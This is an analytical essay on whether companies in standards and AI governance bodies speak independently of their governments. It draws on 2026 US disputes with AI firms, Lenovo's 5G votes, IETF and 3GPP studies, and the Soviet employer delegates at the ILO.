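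The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' responses as mixed, although more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order may have been either a legitimate security measure or a bad mistake, but that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate weapon against them. The order's scope supports this view, because it applied to every foreigner and immediately took the models away from Americans as well.

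Washington's intent matters less for the credibility of a company seat. A Dutch minister who accepts that Washington meant no harm has still learned that it can cut off an American company's foreign customers in one afternoon, so she will find it harder to treat that company's promises as its own. If an executive offers her country reliable access, she has to ask whether the American government will allow it, and the American official at the table can answer that better than the executive can. The order therefore increased Washington's control over American companies and made them less convincing as separate voices.

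### Partner, customer and investigator

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Pentagon won in the appeals court, the president and AI executives signed a commitment together. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer, before the signing. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that the company had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

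The investigation may be entirely justified, and the commission was using its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive practices. But an investigation can influence a company even if nobody intends it to. When executives have just signed a document with the president, their company sells to federal agencies, and their lawyers are answering a subpoena, they have several reasons to avoid quarreling with the government in front of foreigners. If they gave a milder speech as a result, an outsider could not tell which reason was responsible.

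The government's different roles can also conflict. The California court noted that while the Pentagon was arguing in court that nobody could trust Anthropic, other officials were talking with the company about the use of Mythos in sensitive areas. A company that has offended one department may still have support in another, and it may be unsure which department's position to repeat abroad.

### How much protection the courts gave

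American companies can contest their government's decisions much more openly than Chinese ones can. Beijing can constrain its companies through Party branches, unpublished travel rules and regulators that companies would be reluctant to sue. Washington relies more on contracts and export law, and companies can challenge both in court. Anthropic published its objections to the export order the day the order arrived, and Amodei went to Évian while his company was suing the Pentagon.

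The California ruling was valuable to Anthropic because Hegseth's boycott could have driven away customers and partners far beyond defence. Lin found that the measures threatened to cripple the company and had discouraged others from speaking. Her ruling that the government may not punish a company for criticising it would apply equally to criticism at an international forum.

But Lin had unusually good evidence, because Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment in public and said they were angry about the company's arrogance. The protection is weaker against an official who quietly lets a contract lapse or finds a technical reason to delay a licence, because a judge would have much less evidence of the motive.

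The litigation was also slow. Lin ruled on the full case exactly six months after Trump's order. The appeals court heard its case on an accelerated schedule but didn't rule against Anthropic until September, after the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed. Even if it succeeds, a six-month lawsuit is a poor remedy for a company whose newest model may be out of date within a year.

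The legal basis for the export order was doubtful, and another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over it on 23 June. Anthropic had the most to lose and probably the best arguments, but it complied and negotiated. That got Fable 5 back in 18 days, which a lawsuit probably could not have done. In exchange, Anthropic made promises about future models that the executive order had left voluntary, and Commerce kept the power to reimpose the controls. The possibility of a lawsuit may have helped Anthropic bargain, but nothing in the published terms suggests that it helped much.

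A court was even less useful to OpenAI in June. The company limited GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, so it had no order to challenge.

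## When companies follow their governments and when they do not

Beijing and Washington can both cause serious trouble for a company that opposes them. Technical standards bodies offer some of the best evidence of how often companies go along with their governments, because companies have sat in these bodies for decades and a few of the bodies publish votes. Engineers there write the specifications that let one maker's equipment work with another's. They argue over money as well as engineering, since a company whose patents end up in a standard can charge everyone who uses it. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021), by the Washington think tank ITIF, cites reports that Qualcomm, an American chip designer, could collect up to $16.25 in patent fees on each phone, while Huawei expected $2.50.

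### Lenovo's votes on 5G

In the second half of 2016, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks, had to choose error-correcting codes for 5G. These codes add extra bits to a transmission so the receiver can repair errors. Qualcomm led support for LDPC codes, and Huawei led support for polar codes.

TechNode (2018) reconstructed the votes. In October the members chose a code for the data channel, which carries the user's traffic. Only Huawei voted for polar codes alone. Most Chinese manufacturers preferred a combination of polar and LDPC codes, but Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, voted for LDPC alone, and LDPC won. In November the members chose a code for the control channel, which carries the network's instructions to the phone. This time Lenovo voted for polar codes, and they won.

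Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed the October vote until 9 May 2018, when a post about it spread from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The United States had just banned American suppliers from selling parts to ZTE, which had suspended its main operations. Many people in China were already angry about their country's dependence on American technology, and they accused Lenovo of selling out China.

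Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, replied on 16 May with an open letter that the company's chairman also signed. According to Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018), Liu wrote that Lenovo had supported Huawei in November to protect the company's interests and to safeguard the development of the nation and its industry. He wrote that Lenovo had "resolutely" chosen polar codes although it had done very little technical work on them, and that he and Huawei's founder agreed that Chinese companies should be united.

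Lenovo's November vote came 18 months before the backlash at home, so the backlash could not have caused it. The two votes were also about different channels, so Lenovo could support LDPC for one and polar codes for the other without changing its mind about either. People have since told this story in the wrong order, as proof that Beijing controls Chinese votes. At an event covered by Defense One (2021), Laura Bate of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US advisory body, said that Lenovo's representative voted for Qualcomm's proposal, faced a backlash at home and then changed the vote.

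ITIF reads Liu's letter as a statement that he would follow the Chinese government's wishes. But the passage it quotes is about unity among Chinese companies, and no government instruction to Lenovo is publicly known. According to China Policy's *global 5G standards*, Lenovo's vice-president Huang Ying said that the debates were mainly technical and concerned company rather than national interests, and that many other Chinese companies had also supported LDPC. Huang had a reputation to defend, but TechNode's account partly supports his claim, since the combination that most Chinese manufacturers preferred included LDPC.

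The November vote is harder to explain as ordinary self-interest, because Lenovo voted for a technology in which it had invested little. *From lightbulbs to 5G, China battles West*, Electronics India's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, offers one explanation. Tong Wen, a Huawei researcher who worked on the proposal, said that Huawei officials let the other Chinese companies know they expected support and that, "of course, they heard."

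Pressure from Huawei differs from direction by a government, but because Huawei is a national champion, a smaller Chinese company may worry that refusing it would also offend the government. The effect would look much the same to a delegate from another country, because several Chinese companies would vote together for reasons that had little to do with the code.

The backlash came from the public, and the state does not seem to have punished Lenovo. Caixin Global quotes a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that defended the company's record. Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* reports that nearly 100 Chinese companies and founders, including Jack Ma of Alibaba and Robin Li of Baidu, also took Lenovo's side. Even Huawei confirmed that Lenovo and its subsidiary Motorola Mobility had voted for polar codes in November, China Daily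 reported. Still, the episode showed Chinese companies that a technical vote could be treated as a test of patriotism years later.

### Do companies from one country vote together?

Formal votes in 3GPP are too rare to show how often a company sides with its government. We would need to know that to work out how much a partly loyal company adds to its government's influence. ITIF counted five technical votes in two years, one of them cancelled. Votes are rare because working groups usually talk until nobody objects.

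Chinese members had more than 23% of the votes in 2018, according to a trade publication quoted by CircleID (2018). Huang put the threshold for passing a proposal at 71%, so opponents need 29% to block one. Even voting together, Chinese companies would have needed a few allies to block a proposal and many more to pass one.

In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) looked for manipulation across many standards bodies. They read the comments that 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, sent to a US government inquiry in 2021. One organisation described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two others said the problem existed but described no case. American standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise much the same in private.

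Fifteen submissions are a small sample, and Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that the organisations may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China. They also accept the Wall Street Journal's report that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings received orders to vote for Huawei's proposal, but they conclude that such incidents are exceptions and tend to happen in bodies with government members, such as the ITU.

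Beijing also pays companies for each proposal they submit to an international standards body, which mostly increases the number of proposals. Sheehan and Feldgoise report complaints that Chinese participants send dozens of weak proposals to the ITU's standards arm, and that some American companies have stopped attending as a result. In 3GPP, Huawei had submitted 19,473 contributions on 5G by 2019, more than any other company, and 30% of them succeeded. Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, submitted 15,072, and 34% succeeded.

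*U.S.-China economic interdependence has not declined — it has standardized!* (Ding, 2025) examines co-authorship of 3,555 documents that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published between 2010 and 2024. In a statistical model of the co-author network, the odds that two people wrote together were about four times as high if they shared an employer (coefficient 1.40). There was no statistically significant difference if their employers had headquarters in the same country (coefficient −0.04).

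These are early results from a draft. The model estimates a single effect for all countries, so a strong tendency among Chinese authors could be hidden in the average. Engineers who write a document with foreigners might still side with their compatriots in a dispute. Even so, if national loyalty shaped everyday work in the IETF, some sign of it should have appeared in the results.

*Digital sovereignty and Internet standards* (Nanni, 2022) combines a network analysis of IETF working groups with expert interviews. It finds that the Chinese government does not fully control the country's private companies, which sometimes cooperate and sometimes clash. Nanni reached the same conclusion in a doctoral thesis that also covers 3GPP and ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names.

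Pollock and Taylor, in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, disagree with this reassuring picture. They argue that China seeks dominance over new technologies by taking leadership posts and using procedure cleverly, which a count of votes would not detect. Baron and Kanevskaia, in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, found that Chinese participants hold a smaller share of chairs than of seats in 3GPP, the IETF and the group that develops Wi-Fi. But the attendance figures give Pollock and Taylor some support, because Huawei now sends more people to each of these bodies than any other company, and experience of attending is the best predictor of who becomes a chair.

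Western governments have also used standards for their own purposes, which a study that looks only for Chinese blocs would miss. In PITG's *The Geopolitics Behind Your Phone's Signal* (2025), Niels ten Oever of the University of Amsterdam describes research showing that European and North American governments built surveillance access into telecoms standards. He also found that known security flaws sometimes stayed in the standards for years after someone had proposed a simple fix, which may have suited Western intelligence agencies.

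### American AI companies and Washington

AI forums have no voting record, so any comparison of companies with their governments has to rely on what each said publicly or told reporters.

On 13 May 2026, hours before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. Eastland reported in *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China* that Lehane's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy. The body could start by linking the US government's AI testing centre with similar institutes abroad.

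The American government did not share this position. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. Eastland also noted that officials had indicated they would oppose worldwide governance, although just before the Beijing trip they said they would explore a regular channel for talking to China about AI. At the same briefing, OpenAI called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models, while the administration was preparing an order that kept testing voluntary. OpenAI differed from its government on two important issues at one briefing, with no visible penalty.

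Five weeks later, at Évian, the companies' positions were much closer to the US government's. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to CNBC sources cited by The Next Web. Altman's proposed forum, which would set standards for testing models, also fitted the Trump administration's wish for American leadership.

Lehane now described the forum as a place for "the different democratic countries" to work together, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). That would leave out China, which he had wanted to include in May. OpenAI may have moved closer to Washington's position, or Lehane may have chosen words to suit a G7 audience. French President Emmanuel Macron also talked of cooperation among democracies. But Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared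 the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation and includes China, so the people at the lunch may not have agreed on who could join.

Non-Americans also supported agreeing on standards. Victor Riparbelli, the head of the British company Synthesia, told POLITICO that standards were the most realistic thing to agree on, and Carney accepted that the United States could lead. The main objection came from Mistral's Arthur Mensch, who warned about letting American companies own the standards.

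Standards for testing AI would probably not earn royalties as 5G patents do, but Mensch's worry does not depend on patents. If the tests fit the way American laboratories already work, Mistral would have to pay to adapt and OpenAI would not. The standards could also become compulsory. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that most international standards are voluntary, so companies can ignore a bad one, but the European Union and China sometimes write standards into regulation. An agreement between Washington and its companies would then cost a French competitor money even if nobody at Évian had signed anything binding.

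Amodei departed from American policy on one subject. According to one of CNBC's sources, he told the leaders that they should cooperate on trade in chips and critical components in a way that excludes China. Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and Amodei had publicly attacked the decision the following month. If the source is right, Amodei made this recommendation to other governments five days after the export order against his company, and the American government would probably have preferred that he not make it. He also disagreed with Nvidia, another American company, which wanted to sell the chips.

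The companies also disagree with one another. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five American developers. Anthropic wants a new agency that can block a dangerous model, and has suggested a treaty with China to slow the development of AI that improves itself. Google would let developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejects any review before release and does not discuss international cooperation. Of these three, Meta is closest to the June executive order, which ruled out a compulsory licence, and Anthropic is furthest from it.

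The UN Global Dialogue could allow a broader comparison, because companies and governments answered the same consultation. But the published ranking of priorities compares whole groups, so it does not show whether Microsoft, for example, agreed with the US government. The American official at the dialogue emphasised adoption and economic growth, and a researcher would have to compare a company's submission with that statement issue by issue.

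### Chinese AI companies and Beijing

Chinese AI companies say much less in public about international governance, and most of their known departures from the government's line are mild. Zhipu went further than its government when it signed the safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, but Beijing had never said it opposed companies making such promises.

A senior DeepSeek researcher has been noticeably gloomier about AI in public than the Chinese government. In August 2025 the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for rapid adoption of AI throughout the economy. That November the researcher, Chen Deli, said at the World Internet Conference, which the government organises, that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that he was pessimistic about its effect on society. He did not criticise the plan or ask the government to change it. DeepSeek suffered no visible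 harm after his remarks.

Huawei and Beijing agreed much more closely on New IP, which the industry ministry co-sponsored. But Huawei had good commercial reasons to want a protocol it had helped invent. Ding notes that when the proposal met strong opposition, Huawei began to describe it as a complement to existing standards and accepted that the IETF was the natural place to discuss it.

The table sets these cases beside two others described below, on Chinese wireless security and on American companies' work with Huawei.

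| Issue | Government position | Company position | Cost of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless security, 2003 | China: its own standard compulsory | Chinese companies: increasingly committed to Wi-Fi | None known |
| 5G data channel, 2016 | China: no public instruction | Lenovo: for Qualcomm's code | Public backlash in 2018; no known state penalty |
| New IP, 2019 | China: ministry co-sponsored it | Huawei: proposed it | No dissent |
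| Standards work with Huawei, 2019–2020 | US: blacklisting put it in doubt | American chip companies: wanted to continue | Risk of breaking export law |
| Safety promises at Seoul, 2024 | China: signed neither government statement | Zhipu: signed the company commitments | None visible |
| Effect of AI on society, 2025 | China: rapid adoption | DeepSeek researcher: pessimistic | None visible |
| Global AI body, May 2026 | US: had rejected worldwide governance | OpenAI: US-led body including China | None visible |
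| US-led AI standards, June 2026 | US: in favour | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI: in favour | No dissent |
| Chip sales to China, June 2026 | US: had allowed some | Anthropic: exclude China | Hard to separate from its other disputes |
| Power to block models, autumn 2026 | US: voluntary testing | Anthropic: in favour; Meta: against review before release | Hard to separate from its other disputes |

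The table contains many cases of dissent, but it can't show how often companies dissent. Reporters write about a company that breaks with its government and ignore the many meetings at which it does not, and a company that decides to stay quiet leaves no record. The column on costs is also incomplete, because an official who punishes a company by delaying its licence will not say so.

### Direction, convergence or lobbying

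The best test of whether companies follow their governments is what they do when a government changes course. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its export blacklist, and American engineers then had to worry that discussing a technical proposal with a Huawei employee at a standards meeting might break the law.

American companies wanted to keep working with Huawei despite their government's opposition, because they needed one worldwide 5G standard and could not write it without the largest equipment maker. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed the rule to allow standards work with Huawei. Edison Lee, an analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post, thought feedback from American technology companies had probably convinced the administration that the country could not create its own version of 5G.

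Managing IP's *5G standards crisis* reported that the companies then wanted the limits lifted for other Chinese companies as well. In September 2022 Commerce eased the rules again in response to industry concerns, according to CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*. This earlier record suggests that the companies kept their position and the government eventually adopted it. Someone who looked only at 2023, when the two agreed, might conclude that the companies had followed the government.

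CSIS notes that some American companies, afraid of breaking their government's rules, held back at meetings where blacklisted companies were present. A government can therefore silence a company without changing the company's views, and an outsider who counts only statements will miss this.

China once changed course in a similar way. In May 2003 it announced that all wireless equipment used in the country must follow a Chinese security standard called WAPI. Ding found that China dropped the requirement partly because Chinese companies had committed to Wi-Fi. American trade pressure also contributed. But the companies did not abandon Wi-Fi after the government required WAPI, which suggests that Chinese companies do not always follow government instructions.

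OpenAI's change between May and June 2026 is much harder to interpret. Its proposal stopped including China around the time the administration became more open to international standards. OpenAI may have dropped China to please Washington, which would count as government direction if the company feared losing something. Washington may have adopted a version of OpenAI's idea, since Lehane said in May that the company had already suggested to people in Washington that the safety institutes be linked. Or both may have wanted American leadership all along and reached the same compromise.

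Some further evidence could separate these explanations:

- **A reversal by the government.** If Washington invited China to join the forum and OpenAI welcomed the decision, that would fit both direction and its original position in May. If Washington turned against the forum and OpenAI kept campaigning for it, direction would be very unlikely.
- **Dated drafts.** Emails or policy papers would show whether a company suggested a position before officials adopted it. Public statements come too late for this, because a company usually lobbies in private first.
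- **Foreign companies with similar interests.** If Cohere, the Canadian developer, backed American leadership as strongly as Anthropic did, shared commercial interests would be the better explanation. Mensch's objection points the other way, although Mistral has its own reasons to resist American standards.
- **Secret ballots.** A company that supports its government in an open vote but not in a secret one is probably under pressure. The Wall Street Journal's investigation included a 3GPP election at which the chairman warned Chinese representatives not to take phones into the voting booths, presumably because they could photograph their ballots and prove how they had voted.

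A company's willingness to lose money can suggest that it is following its government, but it may have other reasons. Lenovo supported polar codes despite having little stake in them, which looks like pressure. It may also have wanted Huawei's goodwill for a later vote, since companies in standards bodies routinely trade favours.

### Can a company be independent?

Some people think a company can never hold an independent seat if its government can compel it. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law, came close to this view when he argued that what matters is whether a Chinese company could refuse its government, regardless of what the statutes authorise. ITIF similarly argues that China's national security laws make it less likely that a private company can stay independent, and that even indirect government control is a serious risk. On this view, Lenovo's vote for LDPC proves very little,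 because the Chinese government had not yet asked for anything.

Nanni finds that Chinese companies compete with one another and that their government does not fully control them. Seats for Huawei and Lenovo are therefore not simply two more seats for Beijing. Sheehan and Feldgoise add that manipulation is rare and usually fails, because other engineers can reject a bad proposal and companies can ignore a bad standard.

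Clarke's supporters could answer that these researchers mostly observed routine business. A government has no reason to interfere in most technical arguments and can save its pressure for the few it cares about. In an AI forum, those may be the most important ones, such as whether foreign inspectors can examine a country's models. Sheehan and Feldgoise themselves accept that Chinese companies remain part of a system in which the state uses standards as industrial policy.

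I think this argument is a good answer to anyone who claims that Chinese companies are independent on every subject. It is a weaker reason to treat them as government mouthpieces, because anyone who makes it accepts that the companies speak for themselves most of the time. It would also exclude more companies than most of its supporters want. Washington made Anthropic withdraw its best model worldwide in June 2026, and ten Oever's research suggests that European governments also got what they wanted from telecoms standards. If the power to compel a company is enough to disqualify it, no large company anywhere can have an independent seat.

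The best evidence that AI companies can act independently of their governments is dissent that loses them money. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business rather than accept the government's terms, which a company only pretending to be independent would probably not have done. But Anthropic was defending limits on the use of its own product. It might be far less willing to lose money over an international testing standard, so this dispute is only weak evidence of how it would act in another.

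Foreign customers may also make a company more independent, but they did not stop Lenovo from appealing to patriotism. Lenovo earned about three-quarters of its revenue outside China in 2018 and had an obvious interest in looking neutral, yet Liu's letter responding to the backlash stressed loyalty to the country and called Lenovo a national brand. Sounding nationalistic might have slowly reduced its laptop sales abroad, but angry customers at home were threatening its reputation that week.

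Zhan Jiang, a journalism professor in Beijing, told Sixth Tone that nationalism could create a "spiral of silence", in which people who disagree stop saying so. Jack Ma objected at the time to competitors who pinned political labels on one another. Ma and the other founders were free to defend Lenovo in 2018, but they defended its patriotism, and none of them seems to have argued that a Chinese company may vote for an American technology whenever it likes.

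A company with business in two countries may also face pressure from both. In 2018 Qualcomm was waiting for Chinese regulators to approve its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP. CircleID linked the delay to trouble between the United States and China, and Qualcomm abandoned the purchase that July. Such a company is not free, but neither government can count on it as a second voice, because it has something to lose by siding with either.

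A delegate's employer can matter even when the rules say the delegate does not represent it. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, studied 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people in 3GPP and the IETF. Delegates to 3GPP represent their companies, while participants in the IETF are supposed to speak only for themselves. In both bodies, experience and expertise were the main factors in who became chair of a working group. Working for a leading company gave people a significant additional advantage in the IETF but not in 3GPP.

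Qualcomm and Intel helped fund the research centre behind the study, and both have an interest in showing that company delegates behave well. The result also concerns employers rather than governments. Still, employers had more influence over appointments in the body where they officially had no influence, which is a reason not to take a declaration of independence at face value.

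## The Soviet employer delegates at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, is the closest precedent for companies in AI forums because it gives employers their own vote alongside governments. Its members have argued since the 1920s about delegates who seem to speak for their governments. The Soviet Union, one of those members, had no private employers to send as delegates.

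The victors of the First World War founded the ILO in 1919, partly because they feared that revolution would spread from Russia. La Hovary (2015) explains in *A Challenging Ménage à Trois?* that they could not offer workers only an advisory role because strikes were breaking out across Europe. They made the organisation tripartite, so that government, employer and worker delegates all take part in its decisions.

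### Four delegates from each country

Each member country may send four delegates to the annual International Labour Conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually. The government nominates all four, but under the ILO's constitution it must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, "if such organizations exist".

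A government that directs its country's employer and worker delegates has four votes instead of two. Suppose that 50 countries send full delegations, with 200 votes between them, and that ten governments direct all four of their delegates. Those ten governments have 40 votes rather than 20. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so 67 votes can block it. The ten governments would need 27 more votes to block a convention, instead of 47.

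The constitution also gives governments a reason to fill both non-government seats. If a country sends a worker but no employer, the worker may speak but not vote. The Soviet delegation of June 1936 was in this position, so adding an employer would give the government two more votes, the employer's and the worker's.

In the full Conference, and in the Governing Body that runs the ILO between conferences, governments have half the votes and employers and workers have a quarter each. In most committees, each group has a third. La Hovary notes that the Conference normally adopts the committees' decisions unchanged, so a committee seat can be worth more than a vote in the full Conference.

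Anyone who doubts that a government chose a delegate properly can object to the delegate's credentials. A Credentials Committee with one member from each group examines the objection, and the Conference can exclude the delegate by two-thirds of the votes cast. Van der Kooy (1977), in *What is the substance of tripartism in the international labour organisation?*, notes that the committee needs a protest before it can examine anyone closely and can only propose an exclusion. The Conference rarely excludes a delegate. La Hovary names only Myanmar's worker delegate as an example, though Van der Kooy also describes a South African dispute in 1963 in which the Conference sided with a minority of the committee.

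### The shipowners' letter

The Soviet Union joined the ILO in 1934 and first sent an employer delegate in October 1936, to two conferences on maritime labour. The delegate, Alfred Kaulin, ran the maritime services department of the People's Commissariat for Water Transport, which was in effect a ministry. In *Soviet Employers in the ILO*, Windmuller uses the ILO's minutes to reconstruct the dispute that followed.

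Most of the other employer delegates were shipowners or worked for shipping associations. They wrote to the president of the conference that, as far as they knew, the Soviet government had appointed Kaulin without consulting any employers. They argued that if he was really a government official, appointments like his would give "an undue preponderance of votes to certain Governments".

The shipowners did not formally challenge Kaulin's credentials, but asked the Governing Body to consider the question instead. Windmuller suggests that they did not know ILO procedure well and were afraid of setting a bad precedent. A 1932 rule barred objections that relied on facts the Conference had already dismissed, so losing once could have prevented employers from objecting again.

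### Whether a state can be an employer

The Governing Body asked the International Labour Office, the ILO's secretariat, for a note on the constitutional question. The Office strongly supported the Soviet position. It argued that an employer is whoever performs the social function of employing people, and that a state can do this just as a private owner can. Almost every worker has an employer, and that employer has a right to take part in the ILO.

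The Office required only that it be possible to distinguish the government from the state. The government represents the interests of the whole community, while the state also includes public services such as railways. The Office therefore thought it normal for the Soviet employer delegate to be a state official.

This condition is too easy to meet. A country's railway administration can be separate from its cabinet even if the cabinet can dismiss the head of the railways for voting the wrong way. This separation shows that there is an employer to represent, but not that the employer can disagree with the government.

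H. C. Oersted, the Danish spokesman for the Employers' Group, replied in May 1937. He pointed out that the British proposals of 1919 had used the term "non-Government" delegates, which he took to mean delegates independent of their governments. The founders had never mentioned a difference between state and government, which Oersted called "a subtle and interesting distinction" that nobody could defend. He argued that there was no point in having employer and worker delegates unless they could speak and vote without government direction.

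Léon Jouhaux, the French trade unionist who led the Workers' Group, answered that many of the employer delegates were paid officials of business associations who had little chance to act as employers, whereas the Soviet delegates were managers. Harold Butler, the Office's director, added that an employer was anyone who provided work for pay.

Jouhaux and Butler had a good argument about expertise, since a Soviet port manager may well know more about employing dockers than a lawyer from a shipowners' association. But Oersted was asking whether the manager could vote against Moscow, and expertise would not help him do that. Boris Markus, the Soviet member of the Governing Body, said that his country would not change its economic system, so the others had to accept its employer delegates or deny it a full delegation. He did not try to show that a manager could vote against Moscow.

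### Fascist Italy's worker delegates

The employers had taken the opposite position for more than a decade. Every year from 1923, the Workers' Group objected to the worker delegates from Fascist Italy, whose unions were under government control. Employers and governments voted the objections down each time, on the ground that Italy had no other workers' organisation for the government to consult. This followed the constitution's wording about organisations that exist, but it rewarded governments for crushing independent unions, since they could then choose the worker delegate themselves.

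After losing again in 1932, Jouhaux told the Conference he hoped that the Soviet Union would join and send the directors of its great industrial enterprises as employer delegates. He said the employers would refuse to accept them, and the workers could then treat the employers as the employers had treated the workers. Oersted replied that his group was ready to accept a Russian employer, provided he was a genuine one.

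Five years later, Oersted made arguments very similar to the ones that had failed for Jouhaux, and Jouhaux drew everyone's attention to the similarity. The employers could have replied that they had been wrong about Italy, but Windmuller does not report that they did.

Windmuller thinks the employers' record damaged the moral basis of their case, if not the legal one. It also lost them votes. Employers and workers together have half the votes in a Conference of complete delegations, so to exclude a delegate they would also need a third of the government votes. That would have been difficult, but far more realistic than the employers starting with only their own quarter. The employers had sided with governments over Italy, which gave the workers little reason to help them.

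### Eight votes to seven

In June 1937 the Soviet government named another employer delegate, Nicolas Andreev, after the Conference had already opened. He directed a Moscow textile factory, so he looked more like an employer than Kaulin had. The employers offered not to challenge him if the Conference would have the question sent to the Permanent Court of International Justice, then the world court. They settled for a promise that the Governing Body would examine it.

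Oersted then had the question moved to a committee with five members from each group, where the employers had a third of the votes and needed three more. All five government members were against him, but two of the workers, Corneille Mertens of Belgium and Charles Schurch of Switzerland, sided with him. Mertens said that the employers had never supported the workers' protests, but that their claim was legitimate. Carter Goodrich, who represented the American government, remembered that Mertens also had a more personal motive, being a passionate anti-communist because his daughter had married a communist.

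On 31 January 1938 the committee refused, by 8 votes to 7, to send the question to the court. A few days later the Governing Body met in private and upheld the refusal by 20 votes to 8. The employers had eight seats there, so they probably had almost no support outside their own group.

Governments said little about whether Andreev was independent. Germany had already left the ILO, Italy had just announced that it would leave, and the Western democracies hoped for Soviet help against Hitler. Ernest Mahaim, a Belgian government representative who had helped to design the ILO in 1919, accepted that the question would eventually have to go to the court but thought that this was a bad time.

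The other governments avoided a ruling in order to keep the Soviet Union as a member, but this concession may have been pointless. Windmuller thinks that it may have decided to stop taking part as early as the summer of 1937. The Soviet Union sent no delegation to the 1938 Conference and attended no more meetings before the League of Nations expelled it in December 1939 over its war with Finland.

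### The return in 1954

The Soviet Union rejoined the ILO in 1954, and the dispute began again. The Press' *Communists in I.L.O* (1954) reported that William McGrath, the chief American employer delegate, told the Conference there were no free employers or workers in Russia. He threatened to recommend that his government never send another employer delegation. Amazasp Arutiunian, a Soviet adviser, replied that his country could not accept a rule that employers had to be capitalists.

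The Soviet Union came with six other communist members, including Byelorussia and Ukraine. These two were Soviet republics with their own memberships, so although the ILO gave every member the same number of seats, Moscow could count on three delegations and up to 12 votes.

The Soviet government had also learned to choose delegates with suitable jobs. *The USSR and ILO* (Jacobson 1960) lists the directors of the Dinamo plant, an electrical works, a machine-tool factory and the Caspian Sea Shipping Company as the Soviet employer delegates of the 1950s. None of these men held a ministry post like Kaulin's, which had been easy to attack. According to Van der Kooy, employers from market economies replied that central planning left factory managers with no freedom to set policy. They now objected to the whole economic system, so no choice of delegate could have satisfied them.

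The Conference accepted the Soviet delegates in 1954, as it had in 1937. Beigbeder (1979), in *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization*, gives the Conference's two main reasons. The first was that every member had a right to a complete delegation. The second was that a check of a worker delegate's credentials should establish whether he came from the country's most representative union, not whether its workers were free to form another. The Conference also accepted worker delegates from Spain and Portugal, then right-wing dictatorships, so communist governments were not the only ones to benefit.

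### The McNair report

The ILO then commissioned an inquiry into the independence of employers' and workers' organisations. Lord McNair, a British judge and former president of the International Court of Justice, led the committee, which reported in 1956 and attached studies of individual countries.

The committee needed a standard to judge them by. It found that the ILO had no official explanation of the principles behind its tripartite structure, as La Hovary notes, so it worked out the purpose itself. In its view, the structure was meant to let workers and employers "exercise their own influence" on discussions of industrial matters and make their own contributions. This is closer to Oersted's position than to the Office's, because a factory director who votes as his government tells him to adds to the government's influence, however well he knows his factory.

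According to Beigbeder, the committee found that a strict requirement of autonomy might shut out employers and workers from a large proportion of member states, not only the socialist ones. The employers who wanted to exclude the Soviet delegates could no longer present the Soviet Union as an exception. Any rule strict enough to remove the director of the Dinamo plant would also have removed delegates from countries that the Western governments wanted to keep.

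The problem soon grew as the ILO expanded from 61 members in 1950 to 121 in 1970, mostly because former colonies joined. In many of the new member states the government controlled the employers' and workers' organisations, but Beigbeder writes that nobody objected to their delegates. By then, if the ILO had insisted that delegates be strictly independent of their governments, it would have had to turn away much of Africa and Asia just as countries there were gaining independence.

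### Seats on committees

The Employers' Group could not keep the Soviet delegates out of the Conference, but it could leave them off committees, because each group normally chose its own committee members. The communist delegates appealed to the Conference, which voted in June 1954 to seat the employers from all seven countries on its committees as deputy members with voting rights, pending a ruling on their credentials.

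Jacobson points out that the employers had helped to create the power that the Conference used against them in the 1950s. In the 1920s the Workers' Group had refused to put Fascist Italy's delegates on committees. In 1925 the employers suggested a rule to get round such refusals, and in 1932 the Conference adopted one with their support. The workers had objected that a group should be free to choose its own representatives, the same argument the employers made in the 1950s.

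In 1959 the Conference adopted new procedures that further reduced the Employers' Group's control over its committee seats. This is probably the compromise that La Hovary calls the "Ago formula", presumably after Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer who chaired one of the ILO's committees in the 1950s. The procedures gave delegates from communist countries a better chance of a seat on the committees that draft ILO standards, without requiring the other employers to agree that these delegates were independent.

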